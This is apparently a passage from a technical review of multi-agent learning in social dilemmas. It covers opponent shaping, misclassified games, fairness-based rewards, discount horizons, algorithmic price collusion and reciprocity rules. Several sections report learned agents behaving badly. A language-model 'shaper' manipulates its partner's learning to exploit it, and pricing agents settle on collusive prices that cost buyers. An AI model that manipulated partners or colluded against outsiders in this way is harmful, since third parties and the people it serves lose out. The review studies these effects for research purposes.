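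An extorting agent makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner but keeps most of the benefit. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such agent cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and never after mutual defection. If the partner always cooperates, the extorting agent cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and earns an average of 3.73 per round, while the partner earns 1.91. If the partner always defects, both soon earn 1 per round. A partner that learns from its payoffs therefore shifts towards cooperation, even though the extorting agent gets three quarters of the joint gain over mutual defection.

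Two of these extorting agents eventually get stuck in mutual defection and earn 1 each. Either could then earn 1.91 by cooperating, so each has an incentive to give in. Mutual extortion is therefore unstable, although these payoffs alone don't determine whether one or both agents will give in.

Meulemans and colleagues had earlier found that this pressure leads to cooperation when slow-learning agents shape fast-learning ones. Weis and colleagues gave both roles to the same agent. Their agents are recurrent neural networks that receive the whole history of an episode and can adapt to a partner within it without changing their weights, which is known as in-context learning. Training changes the weights slowly, between episodes.

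Weis and colleagues had agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for 100 rounds per episode. In half their episodes, the agents played with another learning agent. In the other half, they played with a fixed partner that chose its actions based only on the previous round, using five randomly chosen cooperation probabilities. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had. The researchers trained some agents with a standard actor-critic method and others with their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A PPI agent learns to predict observations, actions and rewards, simulates the next 15 rounds, and makes actions with higher predicted returns more likely. Learning agents came to cooperate with one another under both methods, each run with ten seeds.

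Two further experiments changed the training conditions, and both led to mutual defection. In the first, the agents received the fixed partner's probabilities at the start of each episode, or a signal that the partner was another learner, so they had no need to infer anything from its behaviour. In the second, they met only other learners, so they had little to infer. For PPI, the second experiment also replaced the data used for initial training with random actions, so the mix of partners was not the only change.

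Weis and colleagues then tested the proposed mechanism one step at a time:

1. They trained PPI agents only against the fixed partners. The agents learned to identify each partner's policy and to find a good response to it within the episode.
2. They froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, and earned more than its victim by exploiting the way it adapted.
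3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each one's play made the other cooperate more within an episode, weight updates reinforced this, and the pair learned to cooperate.

This evidence is stronger for PPI than for ordinary reinforcement learning. Actor-critic agents also started to cooperate in the third step, but with some seeds the pairs later fell back to mutual defection. In the second step, the actor-critic agent earned about 1.25 per round, compared with 0.9 for the PPI agent, but its exploitation was irregular and may have relied on quirks of the particular agent it exploited.

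Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could work in large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied data, but they tested only small networks in one game. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained on their own rewards turned greedy, and playing against earlier versions of themselves did not prevent this. This result is compatible with Weis and colleagues' suggestion, because the earlier versions were far less varied than random policies and the ten-round games left little time to adapt. A direct test would train language models in longer games against a deliberately mixed set of partners.

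### Shaping another language model

A shaping agent can also learn to influence its partner without knowing the partner's learning rule. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, did this with two copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, a model of about 2 billion parameters. One copy was an ordinary learner that updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and maximised its total reward over all of them. It also received a running count of each outcome. Because its reward covered several of the partner's updates, the shaper could learn which behaviour changed the partner's policy in ways that increased the shaper's reward.

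The table compares pairs of ordinary learners with pairs in which one agent was a shaper. Values are average rewards per round, and the payoffs differ from those elsewhere in this report. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they choose different sides.

| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
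| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In Chicken, the shaper quickly stopped swerving, which made its partner swerve every time, so the roles were no longer left to chance. In the Stag Hunt, 90% of ordinary pairs learned to hunt hares, but every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag. Shaping solved the coordination problem there because the best outcome for the shaper was also the best for its partner.

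In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner earned less than the payoff of 1 it could have gotten by always defecting. The shaper first reduced its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally lowered it again gradually. This is more extreme than the extortion that Press and Dyson described, which leaves the partner better off cooperating. It depends on the partner continuing to cooperate after defecting would earn it more. The evaluation used the two agents as they were at the end of training, so the partner might have recovered if it had kept learning.

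The shaper did just as well against partners that started out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past outcomes did not reproduce the effect. But Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, in games with two actions, and it output only a single word or letter each round. How much a shaper would gain or lose from conversation is unknown.

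Whether shaping leads to cooperation or exploitation depends on the shaper's reward and on how its partner responds. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that it was highest for mutual cooperation, both agents cooperated and the partner received a payoff of 2.86. When they instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, it cooperated while its partner defected. With its ordinary reward, a shaper has an incentive to share the gains only if its partner can withhold them, as another LOLA agent does in Foerster and colleagues' experiments.

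Freezing an agent's weights once it is in use would prevent exploitation by a shaper that works through weight updates, such as the one Garcia Segura and colleagues trained. It would not be enough to protect an agent that adapts in context, since the victim in Weis and colleagues' second step also had frozen weights. Such an agent would also need to have learned to retaliate. The fixed Advantage Alignment agents are some evidence that training can achieve this, at least against a new agent that learns from its own reward.

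## What goes wrong when the game is misclassified

A learning method can work as intended and still do badly because its designer chose it for a different game. *Noisy Games* (2023) calls such cases misinformation games. Each player acts on a payoff table that it has no reason to doubt, but its actual payoffs come from another table. This happens to an agent that trains in a simulator with the wrong payoffs and then acts with fixed weights, and to an agent whose training reward was meant to solve a different dilemma.

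### What each mistake costs

Suppose an agent defects if it assumes the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it assumes a Stag Hunt, it cooperates because it expects its partner to cooperate too. If two agents both assume Chicken, the first yields and the second does not. The table shows what a pair earns when both agents make the same assumption.

| True game | Both assume Prisoner's Dilemma | Both assume Stag Hunt | Both assume Chicken |
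|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Stag Hunt | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Chicken | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |

Two agents that treat the Stag Hunt as a Prisoner's Dilemma get 2 each when they could get 4 each. Neither agent can fix this alone, because a lone hunter gets 0. Two agents that treat Chicken as a Prisoner's Dilemma both get 0, although either could get 1 by yielding. This loss is easier to correct, because one agent will eventually yield if both keep learning from their own rewards. In the Stag Hunt, agents that learn this way will keep getting 2 each.

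If both agents assume the game is a Stag Hunt, they get 3 each in the other two games, which is better for the pair than identifying the game correctly. This lasts only as long as neither agent discovers the true payoffs. The next table shows what happens when one agent is mistaken and its partner knows the true game and plays the best reply.

| True game | Agent's assumption | Agent | Partner | Who bears the cost |
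|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | 0 | 5 | The agent |
| Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 2 | Both |
| Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 1 | The partner |
| Chicken | Stag Hunt | 1 | 4 | The agent |

The first row covers a team-reward learner that meets a selfish partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The learner gets 0 when defecting would get it 1. The loss doesn't show in its training score, which is the average of the two agents' rewards, 0 and 5. That average is 2.5, above the 1 it would record under mutual defection. The designer will notice the loss only by logging each agent's own game reward.

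In the third row, the mistaken agent does better than its partner because it never yields and the partner has to. Its designer therefore has little reason to correct the mistake. An agent that always yields gets 1 from the same partners, so refusing to yield gives a higher average payoff than always yielding as long as fewer than three quarters of an agent's partners also refuse.

A designer may be unsure which game the agents face, for example because there were too few test episodes to determine the sign of T − R. Let m be the probability that the game is the Stag Hunt rather than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the partner knows which game it is. Cooperating then earns 4 in the Stag Hunt and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while defecting earns 2 and 1 respectively. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff if 4m > 2m + (1 − m), which means m > 1/3. Assuming the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma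 therefore lowers the agent's expected payoff unless the Prisoner's Dilemma is at least twice as likely as the Stag Hunt.

An agent can also know its own payoffs but be wrong about its partner's. *Game theory analysis when playing the wrong game* (2023) gives an example from Brams, who modelled the 1979–1981 hostage crisis between the United States and Iran. In the model, President Carter is wrong about Khomeini's payoffs. The United States has the same best choice whatever Iran does, so Carter's mistake changes the result he expects but not the choice he should make.

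### A failure to learn that looks like selfishness

Apparent free-riding may be a failure to learn, as in Clean Up, and experiments from 2026 show how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards built a grid world called the Manitokan task, named after a practice among Indigenous peoples of the North American plains of leaving goods for others to find. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent gets another 1 when both doors are open, so the first to use the key has to drop it for the other. Dropping the key is a hidden gift because each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other has already used it.

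A payoff table for this task shows no conflict of interest. Suppose that one policy drops the key after use and another keeps it, that both are otherwise competent, and that each agent is equally likely to reach the key first. Without discounting, the average payoffs are:

| | Partner drops the key | Partner keeps the key |
|---|---|---|
| Agent drops the key | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Agent keeps the key | 1.0 | 0.25 |

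Dropping the key is better by 0.5 in both columns, so there is neither greed nor fear. Yet with all nine algorithms that Malenfant and Richards first tested, agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. They ran each algorithm with ten seeds and gave every agent a recurrent network so that it could remember earlier steps. Some agents learned to open their own door and then almost never dropped the key, which looks just like free-riding. Agents trained with four methods that combine their values into one team value stopped dropping it altogether.

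Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. But when each agent also received its own last action as an input, agents trained with a plain policy gradient method succeeded far more often than random ones, although their results varied widely. The other algorithms in this test still failed. Success fell almost to zero when the researchers gave agents their last eight actions in a shuffled order, so the order mattered too. The payoffs had not changed, and the partner could not see the new input, so the obstacle must have been credit assignment. This test is harder to interpret in games where partners can observe one another, because the extra information can make reciprocity possible.

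A designer who thought the problem was free-riding would probably replace individual rewards with a shared one. When Malenfant and Richards tried this by removing the reward each agent got for opening its own door, success dropped sharply. Penalising agents for keeping the key after using it made them avoid it altogether. A bonus for dropping the key at the right moment sped up learning, but agents still often failed.

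The researchers also added a correction term to the policy gradient to account for how the chance of the collective reward shifts as policies change. In its simplest form, the term uses only the agent's own policy. It made success more consistent across runs, while two versions of LOLA were less stable. The term requires a reward that divides cleanly into individual and collective parts. It remains unclear why the PPO-based methods failed.

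The symptom of this error is that agents do badly even though no policy gains at another's expense. To check for it, a researcher can write a cooperative policy by hand and build the payoff table before changing any rewards. The researcher can also test a single controller for all agents, as in the grid version of the Stag Hunt. In the Manitokan task, one agent with one door and one key learned under both plain policy gradient and PPO, so the basic skills were learnable.

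### Treating unequal agents as equal

A remedy based on comparing rewards assumes that agents who behave equally well earn about the same. *Fairness over Equality* gives a counterexample, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years in every outcome. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers.

| | Second stays silent | Second testifies |
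|---|---|---|
| First stays silent | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First testifies | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Testifying shortens each prisoner's sentence by one year, whatever the other does. Inequity aversion weakens this incentive for the first prisoner and strengthens it for the second. When the first testifies, the gap between their sentences widens by three years, so a guilt weight β reduces the gain to 1 − 3β. When the second testifies, the gap narrows by three years, so an envy weight α raises the gain to 1 + 3α. If β is above 1/3, the first prisoner always stays silent and the second always testifies. The second prisoner exploits the first but still has the longer sentence, so the inequity-aversion term rewards the exploitation it was meant to discourage.

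The same problem appeared in a version of Commons Harvest with ten agents, where apples were worth 0.5 to five agents and 1.5 to the other five. Independent deep Q-learners without social reward overharvested. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents ate the remaining apples. The penalty for being behind was 60 times the penalty for being ahead by the same amount, and the low-reward agents could not remove it by harvesting less. Hughes and colleagues had found that envy helped to protect the apples among equal agents.

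Social value orientation, with equal rewards as the target, had a different side effect. High-reward agents spent more time out of the game than low-reward agents, although both fired their beams equally often. *Fairness over Equality* attributes this to low-reward agents targeting high-reward ones, since removing a richer agent narrows the reward gap. This is plausible, but the reported counts do not show who hit whom.

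The correction has three parts:

- The comparison places each agent's smoothed reward on a scale from its own lowest to its own highest value so far.
- Agents with more influence or higher rewards can receive a heavier social penalty.
- Each agent updates its estimates of others' rewards only when it sees them, and passes these estimates on to agents it meets.

In the prisoners' example, rescaling gives both players 0.67 when both stay silent. When only one testifies, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Two cooperators now receive equal payoffs, and a guilt weight above 1 removes greed for both players. Fear remains, as it does with inequity aversion between equal players.

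With the corrected version of inequity aversion, both agents in an unequal Coin Game collected only their own coins. Ordinary inequity aversion had produced some cooperation there, but less from the agent with higher rewards. In Commons Harvest, both types stayed active and attacked each other less. The researchers tested all three changes together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. They also set the weights for each type of agent by hand. Rescaling can make an agent that others have always exploited appear to be doing well, because its personal best is low.

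Group averages can hide this error. In Commons Harvest, the high-reward agents' steady harvest looked sustainable while the other half of the group stood still. Researchers should therefore report returns, inactivity and attacks separately for each type. They should also draw separate lines for each type in the Schelling diagram, as *Fairness over Equality* does.

Remedies that transfer rewards can also allow for differences between agents. Willis and colleagues (2023) calculated that players in a three-player game with irregular payoffs can keep only 36% of their rewards if all share equally, but 49% if each pair has its own transfer rate.

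### Mistaking a short horizon for a property of the game

The discount factor applies to each step of a simulation, and the length of a step is often arbitrary. Suppose one round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma takes ten steps. With γ = 0.9 per step, the discount factor per round is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is below the threshold of 1/2 for cooperation between grim-trigger agents. With γ = 0.99, the per-round factor is about 0.90. Someone looking only at the learned behaviour might conclude that the first environment is a harsher dilemma, although the payoffs are identical.

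Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that a discount factor of 0.99 per half-hour implies a yearly factor of about 10⁻⁷⁷, so profits a year away count for practically nothing. Frick's pricing agents instead maximise their long-run average profit, which does not require a discount factor.

Willis and colleagues note that repeating a game a fixed number of times leaves the incentives of a single round unchanged. In the last round there is no future cooperation to lose, so a self-interested player defects. Cooperating in the second-to-last round can't change that, so the player defects there as well, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Trained agents don't always defect throughout, however. Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment agents mostly cooperated in games of ten rounds.

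If cooperation changes when only the step length, episode length or discount factor changes, that suggests the game was misclassified. To check, researchers can convert γ to a factor per round and retrain the agents with a longer horizon and the same payoffs. They can also replace a fixed ending with a random one. A 10% chance that each round is the last gives the future the same weight as γ = 0.9 per round. More patience doesn't always bring more cooperation, as Gathering shows, so a longer horizon can reveal a motive to defect that the short one hid, as well as remove one that the short one created. If the agents will meet only briefly when deployed, the test should keep the short horizon.

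### Leaving outsiders out of the group

In their 2023 paper, Willis and colleagues warn that cooperation can harm those whose rewards aren't counted, and give collusion between firms as an example. Two sellers face a social dilemma in which cooperation means keeping prices high and defection means undercutting the other. A designer who gives them a team reward trains them to charge the monopoly price.

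The standard simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used in 2020 shows how the result depends on who belongs to the group. Two sellers with unit costs of 1 offer similar products, and some customers buy nothing if prices are too high. The table compares the equilibrium price of a single round with the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit. Buyers' surplus is what buying is worth to customers beyond the price they pay, measured in the usual way for this demand model.

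| | Price 1.473 (equilibrium) | Price 1.925 (monopoly) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each seller | 0.223 | 0.338 |
| Buyers' surplus | 0.715 | 0.327 |
| Total for sellers and buyers | 1.161 | 1.002 |
| Share of customers who buy | 94% | 73% |

Cooperation raises the sellers' joint profit by 0.229 but leaves buyers 0.388 worse off. It would count as a success if social welfare included only the agents in training. The last row shows a sign of this mistake, since the sellers gain while serving fewer customers. In Commons Harvest, by contrast, restraint increases the number of apples. Adding the payoffs of everyone affected to the table before choosing a reward can reveal the problem.

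The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study were independent Q-learners that chose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period. Although nobody instructed them to collude, they settled on prices well above the equilibrium price. When the researchers forced one seller to undercut for a single period, the other lowered its price, and then both prices rose again. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned punishment, much like retaliation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

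Later work confirms the high prices but casts doubt on the punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market. On average, prices ended two thirds of the way from the equilibrium to the monopoly price, and the response to a forced undercut also reappeared. The researchers then froze the policies and examined them more closely:

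- A forced price increase usually provoked the same price drop as an undercut, which repeats an earlier finding by Epivent and Lambin.
- In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so the recovery after an undercut was not specific to undercutting.
- Undercutting for one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best possible deviation raised profit by an average of 17.5%.
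- When sellers from different training runs met, the price increase above equilibrium shrank by 80%.

This fits Abada and Lambin's criticism of earlier pricing experiments, since the sellers had not found the profitable deviation. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, which relies on reward and punishment, from spurious collusion, in which the algorithms fail to find a profitable undercut. Buyers pay the higher price under both. Spurious collusion is the reverse of the Manitokan failure, because the agents' failure to learn looks like cooperation.

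The explanation affects which remedies work. Breaking up pairs of sellers that have stopped learning would lower prices, but sellers that keep learning may raise them again. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their agents with learning switched on, the gain in profit fell from 85% of the maximum to about 20%, then partly recovered. More exploration may also help, since the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learners that explore enough do not collude. It also finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

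Algorithms other than Q-learning can also produce high prices. Frick trained sellers with soft actor-critic, a method that uses neural networks and can choose any price in a range. They could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. In 36% of cases, learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable. This is some evidence of deterrence, but one-period tests missed the most profitable deviations in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) obtains high prices from much simpler sellers, which neither punish nor learn threats. They fit an inaccurate model to past data and charge the price it recommends.

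Frick describes a 2023 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. When two nearby competitors both adopted pricing algorithms, their average margins rose by almost a third over about two years. When only one adopted an algorithm, its margins did not change significantly. At one price change an hour, 50,000 simulated periods would take almost six years, and a million would take more than a century. The simulations show that such learning is possible, but they do not explain how margins rose so quickly at these stations.

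## Switching policy in response to a partner

Even with a full description of the game, an agent may have no information about its partner. During training, opponent shaping can teach an agent to reciprocate. Researchers can also build in reciprocity by training one policy that cooperates and another that protects the agent from exploitation, then writing a rule that switches between them during play.

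### When reciprocating pays

Suppose two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma without discounting. The table shows the total payoff of the agent in the row.

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat loses only the first round, so it earns 1 point less than defection would. Against another tit-for-tat player it earns 16 points more. If x is the probability of meeting a tit-for-tat player, reciprocating is better when

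30x + 9(1 − x) > 14x + 10(1 − x), which means x > 1/17.

The threshold for n rounds is 1/(2n − 3), which is 1/3 for three rounds and 1/197 for a hundred. In a two-round game, reciprocating is never advantageous. In the Stag Hunt, playing ten rounds lowers the required share of cooperative partners from 2/3 to 2/21.

Unconditional cooperators raise the share of tit-for-tat partners needed for reciprocating to outscore defecting, because a defector scores 50 against them and a tit-for-tat player scores only 30. If a fifth of all partners always cooperate, at least 28% must play tit-for-tat. The calculation leaves out subtler strategies, such as cooperating with a tit-for-tat player for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, which scores 32 instead of the 30 from cooperating throughout.

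### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

Now suppose that each player occasionally does the opposite of what it intended. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5. Another accident either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting for 1 point each. A mistake is as likely to turn defection into cooperation as the reverse, so in the long run the pair spends equal time in all four outcomes and averages

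(3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

This long-run average is the same however rare the mistakes are, and their frequency affects only how soon the pair reaches it. With mistakes in 1% of actions, the average is 2.94 over ten rounds, 2.62 over a hundred and 2.29 over a thousand.

An agent can limit the damage by forgiving some defections, or by retaliating only once defections reach a threshold, such as two in a row. The next table compares these rules. The last two columns assume no mistakes.

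| Response to defection | Average with a copy of itself, 1% mistakes | Average against a constant defector | Best average a partner can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always retaliate (tit-for-tat) | 2.25 | 1 | 3 |
| Forgive one defection in three | 2.97 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Retaliate after two in a row | 2.99 | 1 | 4 |

An agent can forgive at most one in three defections without inviting exploitation. If it forgives each defection with probability g, a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages (5 + 3g)/2 per round, which exceeds the mutual cooperation payoff of 3 when g is above 1/3. The threshold rule handles accidental defections best, but a partner who defects every other round never triggers it and averages 4.

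### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

In a grid world there is no single action for an agent to copy. Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed a solution in 2017, which they called approximate Markov tit-for-tat. It works as follows:

1. Before play, train a pair of agents on the sum of both rewards to get a cooperative policy, and another pair on their own rewards to get a defecting policy, which serves as the safe one.
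2. Start the game with the cooperative policy, and compare each of the partner's actions with what that policy would have done in its place.
3. If the two differ, simulate the game many times from that point. Half of the simulations start with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative one, and both players cooperate afterwards. The difference in the partner's average return is its gain from deviating.
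4. Keep a running total of these gains, called the debit, and continue to cooperate while it stays below a threshold.
5. Once the debit passes the threshold, use more simulations to find how many steps of defection, k, would cost the partner more than α times the debit, where α is above 1. Defect for k steps, reset the debit to zero and cooperate again.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that defects against a cooperator gets 2 points more than it would from mutual cooperation, and in each round of mutual defection it gets 2 fewer. One round of punishment would only cancel the gain, so with α = 1.5 the agent defects for two. A constant defector then earns 5, 1, 1 repeatedly, an average of 2.33 per round, which is less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. The agent averages 0.67 against such a partner because it cooperates again after every punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest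 raising α each time so that the agent returns to cooperation less often.

They also proved that a fully informed partner does best by cooperating whenever the agent does, provided that mutual cooperation is worth sufficiently more than mutual defection. For the payoffs used here, this requires a discount factor above 1/2, the same as for grim trigger. The proof assumes no noise. With noise, the threshold in step 4 matters. If two of these agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with a threshold of zero, one accident ends stable cooperation. The victim punishes for two rounds, the other agent counts the punishment as a new offence and punishes in turn, and both average 2 from then on. With a threshold of 2, the agents don't punish the first accident. But debits do not fade, so a later accident can still set off the same cycle.

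Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in the Coin Game, with 1,000 games for each pairing. The table gives the average total reward of the agent in the row.

| | Cooperator | Defector | Approximate Markov tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Defector | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 69 | −14 | 63 |

The method did nearly as well with a copy of itself as two cooperators did together, and it lost far less to a defector than a cooperator did. Against a defector, though, it still earned 16 points less than another defector would have. If every partner either defects or uses this method, these averages imply that reciprocating earns more than defecting only when more than 34% of partners reciprocate. This threshold is well above the 1/17 from the ten-round calculation, in which tit-for-tat loses only one round to a defector.

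The researchers also tried a grim version that defected forever after any action its own cooperative policy would not have taken. It earned only 2 with a copy of itself, the same as two defectors. Two cooperators can take different routes to the same coin, and the grim version treated every such difference as defection. A harmless detour doesn't add to the debit, because it gains the partner nothing on average.

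In another test, a new agent learned from its own reward while its partner's policy stayed fixed. The agent learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated. It learned to cooperate when its partner played approximate Markov tit-for-tat, and both agents then earned more than two greedy agents did. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat this in their second game, a version of Pong, because training was unstable at the required discount factor.

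The method only works if the agent can see its partner's actions and simulate the game while playing it. Lerer and Peysakhovich also assume that cooperative policies are interchangeable, so that any two of them work well together. That assumption fails in Clean Up if each agent has learned to leave the cleaning to the other.

### Judging a partner by results

The same two researchers also designed a rule that needs only the agent's own rewards. In *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (2017), Peysakhovich and Lerer have the agent cooperate while its average reward so far is above

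(1 − α) × (average reward when both cooperate) + α × (average reward when only the agent cooperates),

and defect otherwise. Here α is between 0 and 1 and sets how lenient the agent is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two averages are 3 and 0, so with α = 0.1 the agent cooperates while it averages more than 2.7. A careful partner can therefore defect in just under 10% of rounds without consequences and average almost 3.2. A partner who has gone too far can win the agent back by cooperating while the agent defects. Each such round pays the agent 5, which is 2.3 above the threshold, so a shortfall of 10 points takes five rounds to repair.

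Over a short game, bad luck can push the average below the threshold even if both players cooperate. The practical version therefore recalculates the threshold at every step from simulated games. It replaces the first average with a low percentile, such as the 10th, of the total reward that cooperating pairs have earned by that step. A lower percentile causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect defectors.

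Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the rule in a game called Fishery, where two agents stand on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Fish start young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature one 3. If one fish starts on each side and the agents catch every fish they try for, two agents who spare the young fish get 3 each, two who catch everything get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets nothing, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents with the rule kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from exploiting them fully.

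The researchers then compared their two methods in Pong. A player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so the pair does best if nobody scores. In a risky version, the other player instead loses 20 points with probability 0.1, which is the same average loss.

| | Outcome rule, Pong | Debit rule, Pong | Outcome rule, risky Pong | Debit rule, risky Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a copy of itself | 0 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
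| Difference from what a defector scores against a defector | −4.6 | −5.2 | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting | 3.3 | 2.6 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the outcome rule does slightly better than the debit rule on all three measures and takes much less computation. In the risky version it fails, and a partner earns 5.7 more by defecting than by cooperating. After a defector scores six points, there is still a 53% chance that the agent has lost nothing from them, so much of the game is over by the time the losses appear. The debit rule depends on expected losses, which are the same in both versions. But it scores worse in risky Pong when paired with a copy of itself, perhaps because noisier simulations produce false debits.

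Luck can also make an honest partner look bad. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment by Cushman and colleagues in which one person divides money by choosing between two dice, a fair one that usually gives an equal split and an unfair one that usually doesn't. An agent using the outcome rule would blame a partner who picks the fair die but rolls an unequal split, and excuse one who picks the unfair die but rolls an equal split. The human subjects also relied heavily on the roll when judging the person who chose the die.

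Permanent damage causes a different error. The guarantees for the outcome rule require that long-run average rewards not depend on where the game starts. In Commons Harvest they do, because a stripped patch never grows back. An agent there would keep getting low rewards, and so keep defecting, even if its partner had started cooperating long ago. If a hidden condition multiplies both players' rewards by the same factor, Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest judging the partner by the gap between the rewards instead.

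### Detecting degrees of cooperation

Both of these methods switch between full cooperation and full defection. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, allow intermediate degrees of cooperation. They train a cooperative policy and a defecting one, then blend their action probabilities with a weight w, where w = 1 is full cooperation and w = 0 is full defection. A policy with w = 0.6 is more cooperative than one with w = 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative.

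A neural network then learns to distinguish the two original policies using short sequences of game images. During play, the agent applies this network to recent images to estimate how cooperative its partner is. It smooths this estimate, adds a small bonus called the reciprocation level, and uses the total as its own weight.

The bonus lets two agents escape from mutual defection. If both started at 0 and copied each other exactly, they would stay there. With a bonus of 0.05 and perfect estimates, each agent moves to 0.05 above the other's previous level at every update, and both reach full cooperation after 20 updates. Against a constant defector, the agent stays at 0.05. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would then earn 0.05 points less per round than if it always defected.

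Wang and colleagues tested the method in Gathering and in a game with one apple and one pear. In the second game, each agent gets 1 point for its favourite fruit and 0.5 for the other, and loses 0.01 points per step. Pairs that both used the method reached full cooperation from every combination of starting policies, even when both began by defecting. This took longer in Gathering, where the network mainly has to detect how often a player fires its beam.

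Wang and colleagues also used partners that alternated between cooperation and defection on a fixed schedule. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the pair earned more in total than if the agent had always defected. They do not claim that the agent itself earned more than it would have by always defecting. In a Prisoner's Dilemma it could not have, because defection is always the best reply to a partner that ignores what the agent does, and reciprocity benefits an agent only if the partner responds to it.

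Detection became less accurate when the partner switched often. In Gathering, each new estimate had a weight of only 2%, so the agent's running estimate took 34 steps to move halfway to a new value. The network was also trained only on policies that the researchers had made, and a partner trained in another way might defect in a way that this training did not cover.

### Leaving instead of retaliating

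An agent that can choose its partners can leave a defector instead of retaliating. Suppose half of a large population always cooperates and half always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Everyone leaves a partner who defects, and those without a partner meet at random in the next round. Cooperators who find each other stay together, so the share of cooperators among those looking for a partner falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/4, and so on.

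| Rounds played | Cooperator's total | Defector's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 10.65 | 10.80 |
| 10 | 23.94 | 18.08 |
| 20 | 52.06 | 30.58 |

After six rounds the cooperators are ahead, although none of them ever retaliates. *Repeated games with partner choice* points out that the option to leave also has a drawback, because defectors can use it to escape punishment. In that paper's simulations of evolving strategies, the option still raised cooperation substantially on balance.

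The rule for leaving is fixed in these calculations, but agents learn it in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024). Twenty Q-learners played 20 rounds per episode with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each round, each agent saw only its partner's last action and decided whether to stay. The agents first learned to defect, but cooperation later became dominant. Many learned to leave defectors and stay with cooperators, a rule called out-for-tat, and many also learned tit-for-tat. When agents met at random every round, defection became dominant.

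Tit-for-tat remains useful because leaving does not guarantee a new partner. If only one pair separates, its two members meet again in the next round, and the cooperator's only protection is to retaliate.

Fan, Leung and Turrini, in *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (2025), extended this to 100 agents that could each have many partners at once. The agents learned both how to play and which links to make or cut. All of them learned to cooperate when there was at least one link decision for every five games, but cooperation was below 20% when links never changed. They learned to leave defectors (out-for-tat) before they learned to retaliate (tit-for-tat). The researchers think this is because leaving brings rewards sooner than retaliating, which protects cooperators long enough for them to learn reciprocity.

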